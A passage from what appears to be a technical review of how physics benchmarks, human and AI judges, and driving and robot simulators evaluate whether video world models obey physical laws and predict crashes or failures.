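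| Task | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels in connected vessels | 96.48 | 99.01 |
| Pendulum period and length | 47.98 | 67.11 |
| Reflection of a light beam | 33.73 | 96.15 |
| Free fall | 26.61 | 34.54 |
| Collision of equal masses | 15.19 | 26.06 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 3.45 | 15.00 |

Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, so the ball was present and fell. But the average physics score for free fall was only 13.88, and most of the 26.61 points came from the consistency check. A ball released from rest should cover distances in the ratio 1:3:5 over three equal intervals, with its speed rising by the same amount in each. By the benchmark's formulas, a ball falling at constant speed would get a physics score of about 6.

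By contrast, every model scored above 93 on the connected vessels, where the liquid should settle at the same height in both arms of a U-shaped tube. But these scores don't establish that the models got the levels right. Here $a$ is 1.0, compared with 0.10 for free fall, and the error is the difference in level divided by at least the height of the frame. If the levels differed by a tenth of the frame's height, which anyone would notice, the total would still be about 96.

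The pendulum task has a similar weakness because half of its physics score is for regular swings. A model that ignored length and drew both pendulums swinging steadily with the same period would get a total of about 65. The best model scored 67, so we can't tell from its score whether it took length into account.

Seedance's overall score of 57.76 averages strict and lenient tests and depends on the choice of constants, so it doesn't mean that 58% of its videos obeyed the laws. Comparisons between models on the same task are more informative. On the reflection task, Seedance and VBVR scored about 96, while no other model reached 50, and several left out the reflected beam.

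A physics score of zero can have several causes. The program usually records a zero when it can't recover the quantity it needs, and Gao and colleagues say that such a zero doesn't establish a violation. All eight models have a physics score of zero for the ice with a stone, where the water level should drop after the ice melts and the stone sinks. A video in which the ice never melts fails to show this event, but it doesn't show an impossible change in the water level. The consistency check passed 56.9% of the videos for the ten hardest tasks and 89.4% for the 15 easiest.

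To test the measurements, Gao and colleagues made 480 simple animations that followed the laws exactly. Their average physics score was 97.53, so the program gives high scores to lawful motion in clean pictures. The animations don't show how well it tracks a blurred ball that changes shape, or whether it reliably gives unlawful motion a low score.

### How reliable the judges are

Human judges can assess scenes that nobody knows how to measure, such as a splash. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people to rate 2,000 videos from eight models, and kept the ratings of 352 after excluding careless raters. The benchmark has 250 prompts and covers 13 laws, such as gravity, the continuity of fluids and the consistency of shadows. Raters scored each video from 1 to 5 on the two to four laws that applied to it, and on general qualities such as whether objects persisted.

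Wan 2.2 and Google's Veo 3.1 tied for the highest average score, 3.28. Veo was better on fluids, at 3.65 against 3.18, and slightly worse on solid objects. Across all models, solid objects had the lowest average, 2.79, compared with 3.08 for fluids and 3.24 for optics.

In PhyGround, Lin and colleagues tell the generator what should happen so that raters have a definite outcome to check. A typical prompt says that a ball rolls across a table, reaches the edge and falls off. Rädsch and colleagues argue instead that a prompt, like an exam question, shouldn't give away the answer. Their approach is better for testing world models, because a planner needs the model to predict whether the ball falls, and a model can do well on PhyGround by drawing an outcome that it couldn't have predicted.

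The human ratings are reliable for ranking models. When Lin and colleagues randomly split the raters into halves, the halves' overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.93. Individual verdicts are less reliable, since two people comparing the same pair of videos preferred the same one 73.0% of the time, excluding ties. A large panel can therefore identify the better generator, but one person's opinion of one rollout is a poor basis for deciding whether to act on that rollout.

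Gao and colleagues compared all three kinds of evidence on the same pairs of videos. People rated 320 of the benchmark's videos on a five-point scale. The first comparison measured how often each method ordered a pair the same way as a reference human rater. The second used direct votes on 160 pairs.

| Method | Same order as the reference rater (917 pairs) | Same choice as the human majority (160 pairs) |
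|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 51.58% | 53.12% |
| Direct judgement by Qwen3.6-27B | 43.40% | 45.62% |
| Another person | 56.60% | 58.54% |

For the last entry in the table, they averaged the agreement between pairs of raters instead of comparing each with the majority.

Because ties count, each comparison has three possible answers, so a percentage near 50% is not equivalent to a coin toss. People using a five-point scale will often give two videos the same rating, while measured scores with decimal places will rarely tie exactly. This difference lowers the measured method's agreement even where its ordering is sensible. Counting ties also helps explain why people agree much less here than in PhyGround, which leaves ties out.

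Measurement did better than the model judge on both comparisons, and people agreed with one another slightly more than with the measurements. But agreement with people is an imperfect test of a measurement, because few viewers would notice that one pendulum's period is 1.2 times another's when it should be 1.41 times. When the measurement and a person disagree about such a video, the person may be wrong.

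The model judge in that comparison received only 24 reduced frames per video, so its results may understate what a stronger judge could do. Larger models also make errors. Gao and colleagues cite the PQSG test, in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of questions about the physics. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 rated videos 14.5% higher than people did on average, and 34.3% higher when it wrote out its reasoning first. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated them 6.3% lower than people did. Overrating is the greater safety concern because it lets more violations through.

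The ratings depend heavily on how researchers word the question. When Lin and colleagues added specific questions about what to look for, Gemini's average rating for fluids rose from 1.86 to 3.29, much closer to the human average of 3.57. Even with such questions, Gemini made serious mistakes. In a video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, it rated the reflection 1 out of 5 because it got the geometry of mirrors wrong. People rated the reflection 4.7.

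Lin and colleagues also trained their own judge, PhyJudge-9B, on human ratings of videos from seven of the generators, and released its weights so anyone can rerun it. On videos from the eighth generator, Veo 3.1, its average bias was 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini. This is an improvement, but the bias compares averages, so ratings that are too high can cancel out ratings that are too low. A judge that gave every video the average human rating would have no bias, even though it couldn't tell a good video from a bad one.

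### Why another benchmark gives nearly full marks

WorldModelBench, a 2025 benchmark with 350 test cases, produces very different results. Its physics score is the sum of five marks, each out of 1, for Newton's laws, conservation of mass, fluids, solid objects passing through each other, and gravity. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's AI team, used it to compare 11 models in the technical report on Qwen-RobotWorld, a video model for robots that takes instructions in ordinary language. Seven of the models scored between 4.80 and 5.00. For gravity, ten scored 1.00 and the other scored 0.98.

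The table compares these scores with results for related models.

| WorldModelBench physics score, out of 5 | Result for a related version on another benchmark |
|---|---|
| Kling 2.6: 5.00 | Kling 3.0: gravity of 5.84 m/s² for dropped objects in WorldBench |
| Wan 2.6: 4.83 | Wan 2.2: 35.66 out of 100 in the Last Exam |
| Veo 3: 4.80 | Veo 3.1: 3.28 out of 5 in PhyGround |
| LTX-2: 4.32, with 1.00 for gravity | LTX-2.0: gravity of 0.57 m/s² for dropped objects in WorldBench |

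The model versions mostly differ, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. But newer versions appear on both sides, and Kling seems unlikely to have gone from perfect physics to little more than half of normal gravity in one upgrade.

A more likely explanation is that WorldModelBench is a much easier test. Lin and colleagues say its yes-or-no scores reach the maximum too easily to separate recent models. A judge who only has to say whether a video violates gravity may well say no when a ball falls at 0.57 m/s², because the ball does fall. A benchmark can be stricter without replacing judges with direct measurement. PhyGround's judges rate one law at a time on a five-point scale, and its average scores are far from the maximum.

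The tasks differ as well. WorldModelBench covers seven domains, including robotics and driving. A robot wiping a whiteboard has little chance to break a law about fluids, whereas Gao and colleagues designed every task to test a particular law. The benchmarks also score missing events differently. If a prompt asks for melting ice and the ice doesn't melt, the Last Exam gives no credit for physics. In WorldModelBench, such a video could lose marks on instruction following but keep full marks on physics.

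Qwen's results provide weak evidence of this. Kling 2.6 was the only model with a perfect physics score, but it also had the lowest score for following instructions, 1.59 out of 3. This is only one model, but a video in which less happens has fewer chances to go wrong. A physics score of 5 is therefore best read as an absence of gross errors in the scenes tested, and it doesn't justify using the model to predict when a falling object will land.

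### Prompts without actions

These benchmarks mostly give the model an image and a prompt, though WorldBench gives some models the opening of a clip instead. None of them runs a model twice from the same scene with different forces or steering commands and checks whether both outcomes are right. A driving model could show every dropped ball accelerating at 9.81 m/s² and still predict the same future whether or not the car brakes.

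Qwen treats a written instruction as the action. In its examples, changing one word of the instruction, such as the object to pick up or the place to put it, changes the video to match. But an instruction to put a glass on a shelf describes a successful result, and the model may just generate that result. Planning requires predicting whether a particular sequence of arm movements would put the glass on the shelf or knock it off. Tests that give the model movements as input, including harmful movements, come closer to measuring this ability.

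An average score is also a poor measure of rare errors. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one video out of 100, there is about a 4% chance of seeing it in the four videos Gao and colleagues generated for a task, but a planner that compares hundreds of rollouts will probably encounter it.

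## Road-rule and realism checks on driving simulators

Companies that build self-driving cars can't practise dangerous situations on real streets, so they test and train their software in simulators. Some learned simulators represent road users as moving boxes on a map and predict their paths. Others generate the video that a car's cameras would record.

A path simulator tests the planner, the part of the software that decides how to drive. The planner receives the positions of nearby road users and picks an action, and the simulator then moves everyone else. This takes little computation, so developers can also train the planner on a huge number of simulated drives. A camera simulator also tests perception, such as whether the software recognises a cyclist at dusk, and it can supply training images of situations that rarely appear in recordings.

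The simplest alternative is to replay a recorded drive with new software in control. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains that the recorded road users can't respond to what the software does. If it brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated road users therefore need to react. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that even models with the best prediction accuracy can behave unsafely or unrealistically when they control traffic in a simulation.

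Many camera simulators don't decide what other cars do. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a model with 2 billion parameters that generates seven camera views and matching laser-scanner data. Its inputs include the car's own trajectory, a map and 3D boxes for the surrounding objects. If the box for another car moves through a red light, the car in the video should too. That traffic violation comes from the program that supplied the boxes, whereas a car that melts or vanishes is an error by the video model. The HelloWorld team distinguishes its generator from a validated driving simulation, which would also need reactive traffic, a model of how actions move the car, and measurements taken with driving software in control.

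### Early failures

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *World Models: The Safety Perspective*, collected examples of failures. In a scene from TrafficGen, a model that places cars on a map and predicts their motion, several cars started and travelled outside the drivable area. In another scene, the cars were in their lanes, but one seriously broke the traffic rules.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the second scene to CTG, a model that applies explicit rules during generation to keep paths realistic. But they cite the paper for LCTGen, a different model that builds scenes from written descriptions, so it isn't clear which model produced the scene. If it was CTG, its rules did not prevent the violation.

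They chose these scenes as illustrations, so the pictures don't show how often such failures happen. The later *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision rate of 8.14% for its traffic model on the nuPlan driving dataset, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. It also more than halved the time cars spent off the road. Even so, its collision rate is still far higher than that of real traffic over a few seconds.

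### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The robotaxi company Waymo runs the main public comparison of path simulators, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each simulator receives a map and one second of recorded motion, and must generate 32 possible futures for everyone in the scene. Each future covers eight seconds and up to 128 road users, according to *ECoSim* (2026).

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) divides the original version's nine measurements into three groups. Kinematic measurements cover speed and acceleration, interactive measurements include collisions and distance to the nearest object, and map-based measurements include driving off the road. In 2025 Waymo added a measurement of red-light violations.

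The challenge doesn't simply count violations. Its score measures how likely the recorded behaviour was under the simulator's futures. For a yes-or-no event such as a collision, this amounts to counting matches. If $c$ records whether a car collided in the real recording and $c_k$ whether it collides in simulated future $k$, the estimated likelihood, leaving out statistical smoothing, is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}[c_k=c]$$

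where $\mathbf{1}[c_k=c]$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real car hit nothing, but the simulated car crashes in eight of the 32 futures. The likelihood is 24/32, or 0.75. Now suppose that the real car ran a red light, and the simulated car does so in two futures. The likelihood is about 0.06, and a simulator in which the car always stopped would do even worse.

The challenge combines these likelihoods into a weighted average called the realism score, which gives collisions extra weight. The best published results are almost identical. AutoWorld scored 0.7865. Its paper lists 0.7857 for RLFTSim, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.7855 for SMART-R1. Waymo isn't holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

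A difference of 0.001 is too small to establish which simulator is safer. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as a training reward, which could teach a model to exploit quirks of the score. But AutoWorld got a similar result by imitating recorded traffic, without that reward, so it's hard to attribute RLFTSim's high score mainly to such exploitation.

Scores from different years are not directly comparable. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page, results before December 2023 were computed with a less accurate method of detecting collisions and off-road driving. Older results also lack the red-light measurement. To compare models across years, *RLFTSim* assumes a perfect red-light score for every model, and its comparison therefore provides no evidence about whether they obey red lights.

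### Matching human violations

A simulator with realistic traffic should include some violations. Suppose real drivers run a particular red light with probability $p$, and simulated drivers do so with probability $q$. If a benchmark scores each case by the logarithm of its likelihood, the average score is

$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This measure is highest when $q=p$. If 2% of real drivers run the light, the best-scoring simulator has 2% of simulated drivers run it. A simulator in which no driver runs the light would score lower.

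In practice, the realism score gives only weak information about such rare events. Its components run from 0 to 1, so if one recorded car in 100 runs a red light, a simulator in which none does still matches the other 99. The number of futures also limits what the score can detect. If a driver has a 0.1% chance of running the light, an accurate simulator has about a 97% chance of showing no violation in 32 futures. Only an average over many scenes can distinguish the accurate simulator from one in which nobody ever runs a light.

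A simulator can match the overall rate of real violations without making them realistic. Real drivers might mostly run a light just after it turns red, while simulated drivers run it in the middle of the red phase, when cross traffic is moving, which is much more dangerous. The challenge also doesn't directly score compliance with most traffic laws, including those on stop signs and right of way. Scoring them would require rules that a program can check.

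The car under test still has to obey the law. A policy trained to copy human drivers can score well on realism by copying their violations, and it can also reproduce those violations at the wrong rates. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained on 52 days of human driving with policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The human-trained model scored higher on realism (0.755 versus 0.725) but had a worse collision rate.

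Safety tests are therefore better when they report violation rates alongside the realism score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) first follows the challenge, which scores only selected road users, and then counts collisions, off-road driving and broken traffic rules among all moving road users. It also reports the share of scenes with at least one violation. The second count can include a crash between two cars that the challenge doesn't score.

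### What people see in generated video

Camera simulators need different checks because a car can follow a legal path and still change shape or pass through a lamp post. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) had ten people rate videos from six driving models on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means frequent violations of physics, 3 means a local but noticeable violation, such as one object passing into another, and 10 is reserved for real footage.

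| Model | Physical plausibility | Behavioural safety |
|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 2.38 | 2.53 |
| OpenDWM | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| MagicDrive | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| DreamForge | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| X-Scene | 2.29 | 2.32 |

These scores are very low, but the differences between models mean little. No video scored below 2 for physical plausibility, and for five of the six models, at least three-quarters of the videos scored exactly 2. The raters also didn't follow the scale strictly, since they gave at least one DiST-4D video the 10 reserved for real footage.

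The behavioural safety score depends on image quality as well as compliance with traffic law. Raters looked for ignored signals, near-collisions and cars driving against traffic, but they also marked a video down if cars vanished or split apart, or if distortion made the lane markings hard to read. Many of these models receive the positions of other cars as input, so their low safety scores may reflect faulty images more than unsafe driving.

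Liang and colleagues also tested whether existing driving software could operate in the generated worlds. In short tests where the software's decisions didn't move the car, its planned paths got scores of 71% to 79% for safety, progress and comfort. When the decisions did control the car, it completed only 6.9% to 13.5% of the route on average. A run ended when the car crashed, drifted off the road or ran out of time. (Only two of the five video models in this test were among the six that people rated.)

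These results don't show how much of the failure came from the generated video, because Liang and colleagues give no route completion figure for the same driving software with real or conventionally rendered images. Software that often crashes the car would do badly even in a perfect simulator.

### Momentum and energy in a crash

A simulator used to study accidents also has to predict what happens when cars hit each other. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called CrashTwin. The full test set contains 300 simulated and 44 real collisions, each with an opening frame and a written description of the impact. A program reconstructs the 3D paths of the two cars from the generated video, then compares their motion 0.25 seconds before and after contact.

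During such a short time, the forces between the cars are much larger than friction with the road, so the total momentum should stay nearly constant. The error is

$$J_p=\frac{\left\|\sum_i m_i v_i^+-\sum_i m_i v_i^-\right\|}{\sum_i m_i\|v_i^-\|}$$

where $m_i$ is the mass of car $i$, and $v_i^-$ and $v_i^+$ are its velocities before and after the impact. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s hits a stationary car of the same mass. If they move off together at 5 m/s, the error is 0. If both are motionless afterwards, the momentum has disappeared and the error is 1.

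A similar test covers angular momentum, which involves the cars' rotation. The energy test penalises only increases, because real crashes turn kinetic energy into heat and bent metal:

$$J_E=\max\left(0,\frac{E^+-E^-}{E^-}\right)$$

Here $E^-$ and $E^+$ are the total kinetic energy before and after the crash. The table shows the average errors for three of the eight video models that Chen and colleagues tested, along with results for crashes that weren't generated by a video model.

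| Source of the crashes | Momentum | Angular momentum | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator, exact data | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Physics simulator, reconstructed from video | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Reference crash videos | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The first two rows show that reconstruction adds a lot of error even when the crash is correct. After every correction, the estimated speed of a car was wrong by about 4 m/s on average, in crashes where the cars approached at 7 to 14 m/s. A momentum error of about 0.3 is therefore compatible with a realistic crash. All eight models had errors more than twice as high, between 0.68 and 0.96, so reconstruction error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

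But the gap doesn't show that the models mostly got the physics of impact wrong. If the cars never come into contact, Chen and colleagues assign an error of 1 on all three tests. Let $n$ be the share of videos without contact and $r$ the average error in the rest. The reported error is then

$$n+(1-n)r$$

A model with an $r$ of 0.31, the same as for the reference videos, would still score 0.96 if the cars failed to touch in 94% of its videos. SkyReel's three nearly identical scores suggest that missing contacts explain much of its result. For accident research, a missing collision is just as serious as a wrong one, but the remedies may differ. When Chen and colleagues trained a smaller Cosmos model further on crash videos, its momentum error fell from 0.89 to 0.65, but some of that improvement could have come from cars touching in more of the videos.

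The tests also miss an obvious violation, in which the moving car passes straight through the stationary one and neither changes speed. Total momentum and energy stay the same, so a perfect measurement would give an error of zero. CrashTwin's other measurements cover smooth motion, stable identity and appearance, but none directly checks whether the cars overlap. A test for overlapping boxes would be useful.

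CrashTwin (Chen et al.) covers general video models and leaves out several specialised crash generators, because users of those generators supply the cars' positions throughout the video, which largely determines the crash's outcome in advance. A realistic video from such a generator is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict a collision.

### When simulated results count as safety evidence

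A public benchmark score applies to the submitted model. Waymo's leaderboard lets researchers compare path simulators, but it can't replace validation of the simulator a company uses to test its own cars. The most useful disclosure for that validation would compare the same software's record in simulation and on the road, including the violations the simulator missed.

HelloWorld reports tests of visual quality, response to controls, consistency between cameras, stability under repeated generation, speed and laser-scanner output. These results matter for generating training data, but they don't establish how often a car that is safe in the generated world would crash in the real one.

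Safety assurance means building a justified case that a system will be acceptably safe in the conditions where it operates. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that accurate prediction is not enough for such a case, and that developers also need to state their assumptions, the limits of the model's uncertainty, the causes of danger and the conditions in which their safety claims hold. For example, a model may learn that crashes are more common in fog, but a safety case for a car also needs to show how the risk changes when fog weakens that car's sensors, and when the car should stop driving.

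Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes validating a simulator according to its intended use. Under the proposal, a company should be able to say, before relying on the simulator, what it must represent for that use, which real-world evidence shows that it does, and where it stops being reliable. The company should also be able to say whether anyone has independently tested that results carry over to real conditions, and who can stop deployment if the evidence is inadequate. The proposal would also require time-stamped records that link what the system perceived and inferred to what it did, and that identify the model and simulator versions. Neither Zou's article nor the Stanford proposal is legally binding.

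It makes sense to validate a simulator for each use, because it can be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another. A path simulator that matches normal traffic may be suitable for testing whether a car brakes too sharply in a queue. Before using it to estimate how often the car will hit a pedestrian, a company needs evidence that simulated pedestrians don't step out of the way more often than real ones. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few such encounters, so footage of real accidents is a more direct test.

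## Whether models predict the harm a bad action would cause

A recording of an accident shows the driver's actions and the outcome. Researchers can give a world model the opening frame and the car's real path, then check whether the rollout contains the crash. If it doesn't, this is a missed violation, however realistic the video looks. The same test works for robots when researchers know that a movement would cause harm, such as dropping a cup.

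The test also needs to include safe actions, because a model that always predicts a crash would pass if it were tested only on accident footage. A planner using that model would never move the vehicle.

### Half a second before a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, by a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives a reason to expect driving models to fail this test. Standard datasets such as nuScenes contain almost no collisions, and the dangerous moments they do contain nearly always end well, partly because the drivers of the recording cars intervened. The team calls this survivorship bias. A model's training data may therefore include many pedestrians stepping into the road but almost none being hit by a car.

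The test used 100 scenes in which the car with the camera crashed, taken from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. Each model received one frame and the car's recorded path, but nothing about how other road users would move. The predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. People then labelled each generated video as a collision or no collision, without knowing which model had made it.

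The team tested two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, and one of their own, which they call a neutral world model. The table shows how often each model generated a collision.

| Model | Crash scenes, 0.5 s before impact | Safe MM-AU clips | Safe nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% or less |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | 1% or less |

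Half a second before impact, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 7 metres away, so uncertainty about the distant future can't explain why Vista and GEM missed so many crashes. A single frame doesn't show how fast the other vehicle is moving, which makes the task harder. But the neutral model was given the same frame, so either the frame contained enough clues or the model had learned to predict crashes whenever vehicles are close.

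When rollouts avoided the crash, the generated car most often left its specified path, for instance by slowing down. In many other rollouts, the other vehicle kept pace with the car or the scene froze, so the gap never closed. Together, these outcomes accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the rest of the missed crashes, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished. In one scene where a van crossed the car's path, the van disappeared in Vista's rollout and the car stopped in GEM's.

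These errors would mislead a planner in different ways. When the generated car slows down, the model has predicted the result of braking, but the planner treats it as the result of driving on. The vanishing van breaks physical law, while a lead car that pulls away does not. The category for frozen scenes also includes videos whose images broke down, so some of these failures may reflect poor video quality rather than a tendency to predict safe outcomes.

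### Training on accidents

To build the neutral model, the team started from a general video generator, Stable Video Diffusion, and trained it on nuScenes and other MM-AU videos. Crash clips made up 41% of the training samples. The team also gave extra weight to errors in the parts of the picture that contain road users. Each element of the compressed video gets the weight

$$W = 1 + q\,\bar{A}$$

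where $\bar{A}$ is larger inside the boxes drawn around road users, and $q$ is 1 if the boxes are available for that frame and 0 otherwise. The squared error of each element is multiplied by $W$. The reasoning is the same as for the ball penalty that Lu and colleagues used in Pong.

It isn't clear how much the weighting contributed to the 86%. The team tested the weighting separately only on how closely generated road users follow paths drawn for them. It helped there, especially with pedestrians, but the model is given everyone's path in those tests, so they don't measure whether it can anticipate a crash.

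The comparison with Vista and GEM also favours the neutral model, which had trained on other videos from the same accident collection, so part of its advantage may come from training on dashcam footage. Training Vista on the same clips would show how large that part is.

The neutral model predicted a crash in only four of the 50 safe MM-AU clips, so it doesn't simply predict one whenever the footage looks like MM-AU. With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The safe clips also come from the calm stretch before anything went wrong, so the test doesn't include near misses, where vehicles come just as close without colliding.

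This gap is serious because accident collections have their own selection bias, since the dangerous encounters in them end in crashes. A model trained on them might learn that every close approach ends in a crash, and testing it on crash scenes and calm clips would not reveal the error. A set of near misses with the same labels would be the natural next test.

False collisions also matter more on the road than in a balanced test. Suppose one prediction in 1,000 starts just before a real crash. Over 1,000 predictions, the neutral model would have an 86% chance of predicting that crash, but it would also predict about 80 false collisions at the MM-AU rate, or up to 10 at the nuScenes rate. A false collision could make the car brake unnecessarily, unless the model predicts a collision for every available action.

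### From rollouts to decisions

The team then used the rollouts to choose between two paths for the car. They scored each path by

$$R = S\cdot\frac{5\,T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

where $T$ measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, $P$ rewards suitable progress and $C$ rewards comfort. All of these run from 0 to 1. The safety factor $S$ is 1 if nobody comes within half a metre of the car during the four-second rollout. If somebody does, after $t_c$ seconds, it falls to

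$$S = 0.5\cdot\frac{t_c}{4}$$

A path therefore keeps at most a quarter of its reward if the predicted collision comes after two seconds, and up to half if it comes at the very end, so the formula penalizes collisions but doesn't rule them out.

When a model fails to predict a collision, the score loses its safety penalty, and what $P$ counts as suitable progress can also change. $P$ rewards slowing down if the rollout for driving on shows danger, and speed if it doesn't. In one scene with a pedestrian dummy crossing the road, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 with the neutral model's rollouts. With Vista's rollouts, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the procedure chose to drive on.

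For a larger test, the team used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 1. They selected 200 scenes in which two driving policies disagreed, with one path scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Choosing paths with Vista's rollouts gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the neutral model's rollouts. An oracle that always picked the better path would score 0.959.

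We estimate from these averages that the neutral model led to the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes and Vista in 58% to 66%, depending on how badly the worse paths scored. Even the neutral model led to a failing path in about one scene in five. The team selected scenes where one path was clearly better, so the results don't show how much the model would help in ordinary traffic, where both paths are usually acceptable.

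The team also collected new footage in Wisconsin. A human drove a van along a test route while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path on a cart. Some of the six trials had snow on the ground, and in some the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the team took five moments before the crossing and five during it, and used each model's rollouts to choose between driving on and braking. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the driver's.

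| Model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

The neutral model's three errors were all cautious decisions to brake at the last moment before the dummy began to move. Vista's 30% is worse than a coin toss, as we'd expect if its rollouts usually made driving on look safe. Neither the site nor the dummy appeared in the neutral model's training data, so its result is also some evidence that it can do well on unfamiliar footage.

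Still, the 30 decisions during the crossing come from only six trials on one route, with the van approaching at about 2 to 4 metres per second, so they are not 30 independent tests. The trials provide evidence only about planning, because neither model controlled the van. The neutral model couldn't have done so, since it took about 23 seconds to generate one rollout.

### Robot movements that should fail

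Robot datasets have a similar gap because they consist mainly of successful demonstrations. In *MIRABENCH*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models trained on such data can predict failure. They took commands that complete a task, such as placing an apple in a crate, and altered them so that the robot should fail. The alterations weakened the grip, opened the hand too soon, moved the hand out of step with the arm, shook the arms, tilted the wrists or made the arm overshoot the object. For models that take written instructions, they described the failure in words.

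The benchmark defines physical adherence as

$$PA(\hat v) = 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k(\hat v)$$

where $\delta_k$, between 0 and 1, measures how badly the rollout $\hat v$ breaks the $k$-th of $K$ physical rules, such as the rule that objects don't disappear. This needs no recording of the real outcome. Optimism bias does depend on the real outcome:

$$OB = \Pr(\text{the rollout shows success} \mid \text{the action would really fail})$$

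Yang and colleagues report $1-OB$ as bias resistance, so a higher score is better. The table shows 10 of the 12 configurations they tested. All scores are out of 100. GR1 marks models trained further on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot.

| Model | Input | Object consistency | Normal tasks completed | Bias resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 21.3 | 14 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 43.3 | 92 | 23.1 |
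| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 38.7 | 18 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 53.0 | 92 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 30.3 | 54 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 10.3 | 76 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 51.7 | 58 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 65.2 | 92 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92.0 | 96 | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 85.7 | 100 | 35.9 |

Kling completed every normal task in its rollouts and kept objects consistent, but its bias resistance was only 35.9. Further training on the GR-1 made the smaller DreamDojo much better at simulating normal tasks but worse at simulating failures. Using a larger model didn't help either. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models lack examples linking bad actions to bad outcomes, and that more of the same training won't provide them.

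The bias score measures whether a model predicts the same outcome when the action changes, which isn't quite the same as optimism. An AI judge compares late frames from the rollout of the normal action with frames from the rollout of the altered one. If most pairs show the object in the same place or state, the model counts as biased. But two rollouts can match because both fail. The 14B DreamDojo completed only 18% of normal tasks, yet the judge found no change in about 87% of the comparisons. Unless the two tests used very different tasks, most of those matches can't be false successes. They suggest that changing the action had little effect on the model's predictions.

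The score can also be too generous, because an incoherent rollout looks different from the normal one and so counts in the model's favour. After a smaller pilot study, Yang and colleagues warn that Wan 2.1's low bias isn't evidence of reliability, since its videos were often too poor to show a recognisable success. The score is best read as a measure of sensitivity to the action, which is still useful because a planner can't avoid bad actions if their rollouts look the same as those of good ones.

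Yang and colleagues also assume that every altered command would fail. A loosened grip might still hold an apple, and then a rollout showing success would be correct. Running the commands in a physics simulator would show which ones fail. Success can also be the correct outcome for some of the written prompts. The one for overshooting has the robot correct its position and then grasp the object, so a model that shows a successful grasp has followed its instructions. Other prompts state the failure outright, which makes the task easier. For these reasons, the scores of text models and command models aren't comparable.

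Small differences between scores in the table mean little. All but one of the 12 bias scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each is based on about 39 comparisons. The judge agreed with people in 87.8% of the cases that remained after Yang and colleagues excluded 82 borderline cases out of 376.

### Predicted and real success

Running a robot policy on real hardware removes the need to assume the outcome. Several groups have compared success rates inside a world model with success rates on a robot, usually by the measure in *GigaWorld-1* (2026):

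$$\rho = \mathrm{Corr}\big(S^{\text{real}}(\pi),\,S^{\text{wm}}(\pi)\big)$$

where $S^{\text{real}}$ and $S^{\text{wm}}$ are a policy's success rates in the real world and in the model. This is a good measure for ranking policies, but it can't detect optimism that raises every policy's score equally. Models can be optimistic across the board. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both models it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, though it had only five real runs for each policy and task.

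A line fitted between real and predicted success rates is more informative. *ProWorld* (2026) compared predictions with real outcomes for 12 combinations of policy and task, and *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predictions with outcomes in a physics simulator for 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. To improve predictions of failure, *ProWorld* added data on failures to the training, and *DreamTrue* trained its model further on counterfactual actions. The table shows the success rates from their fitted lines.

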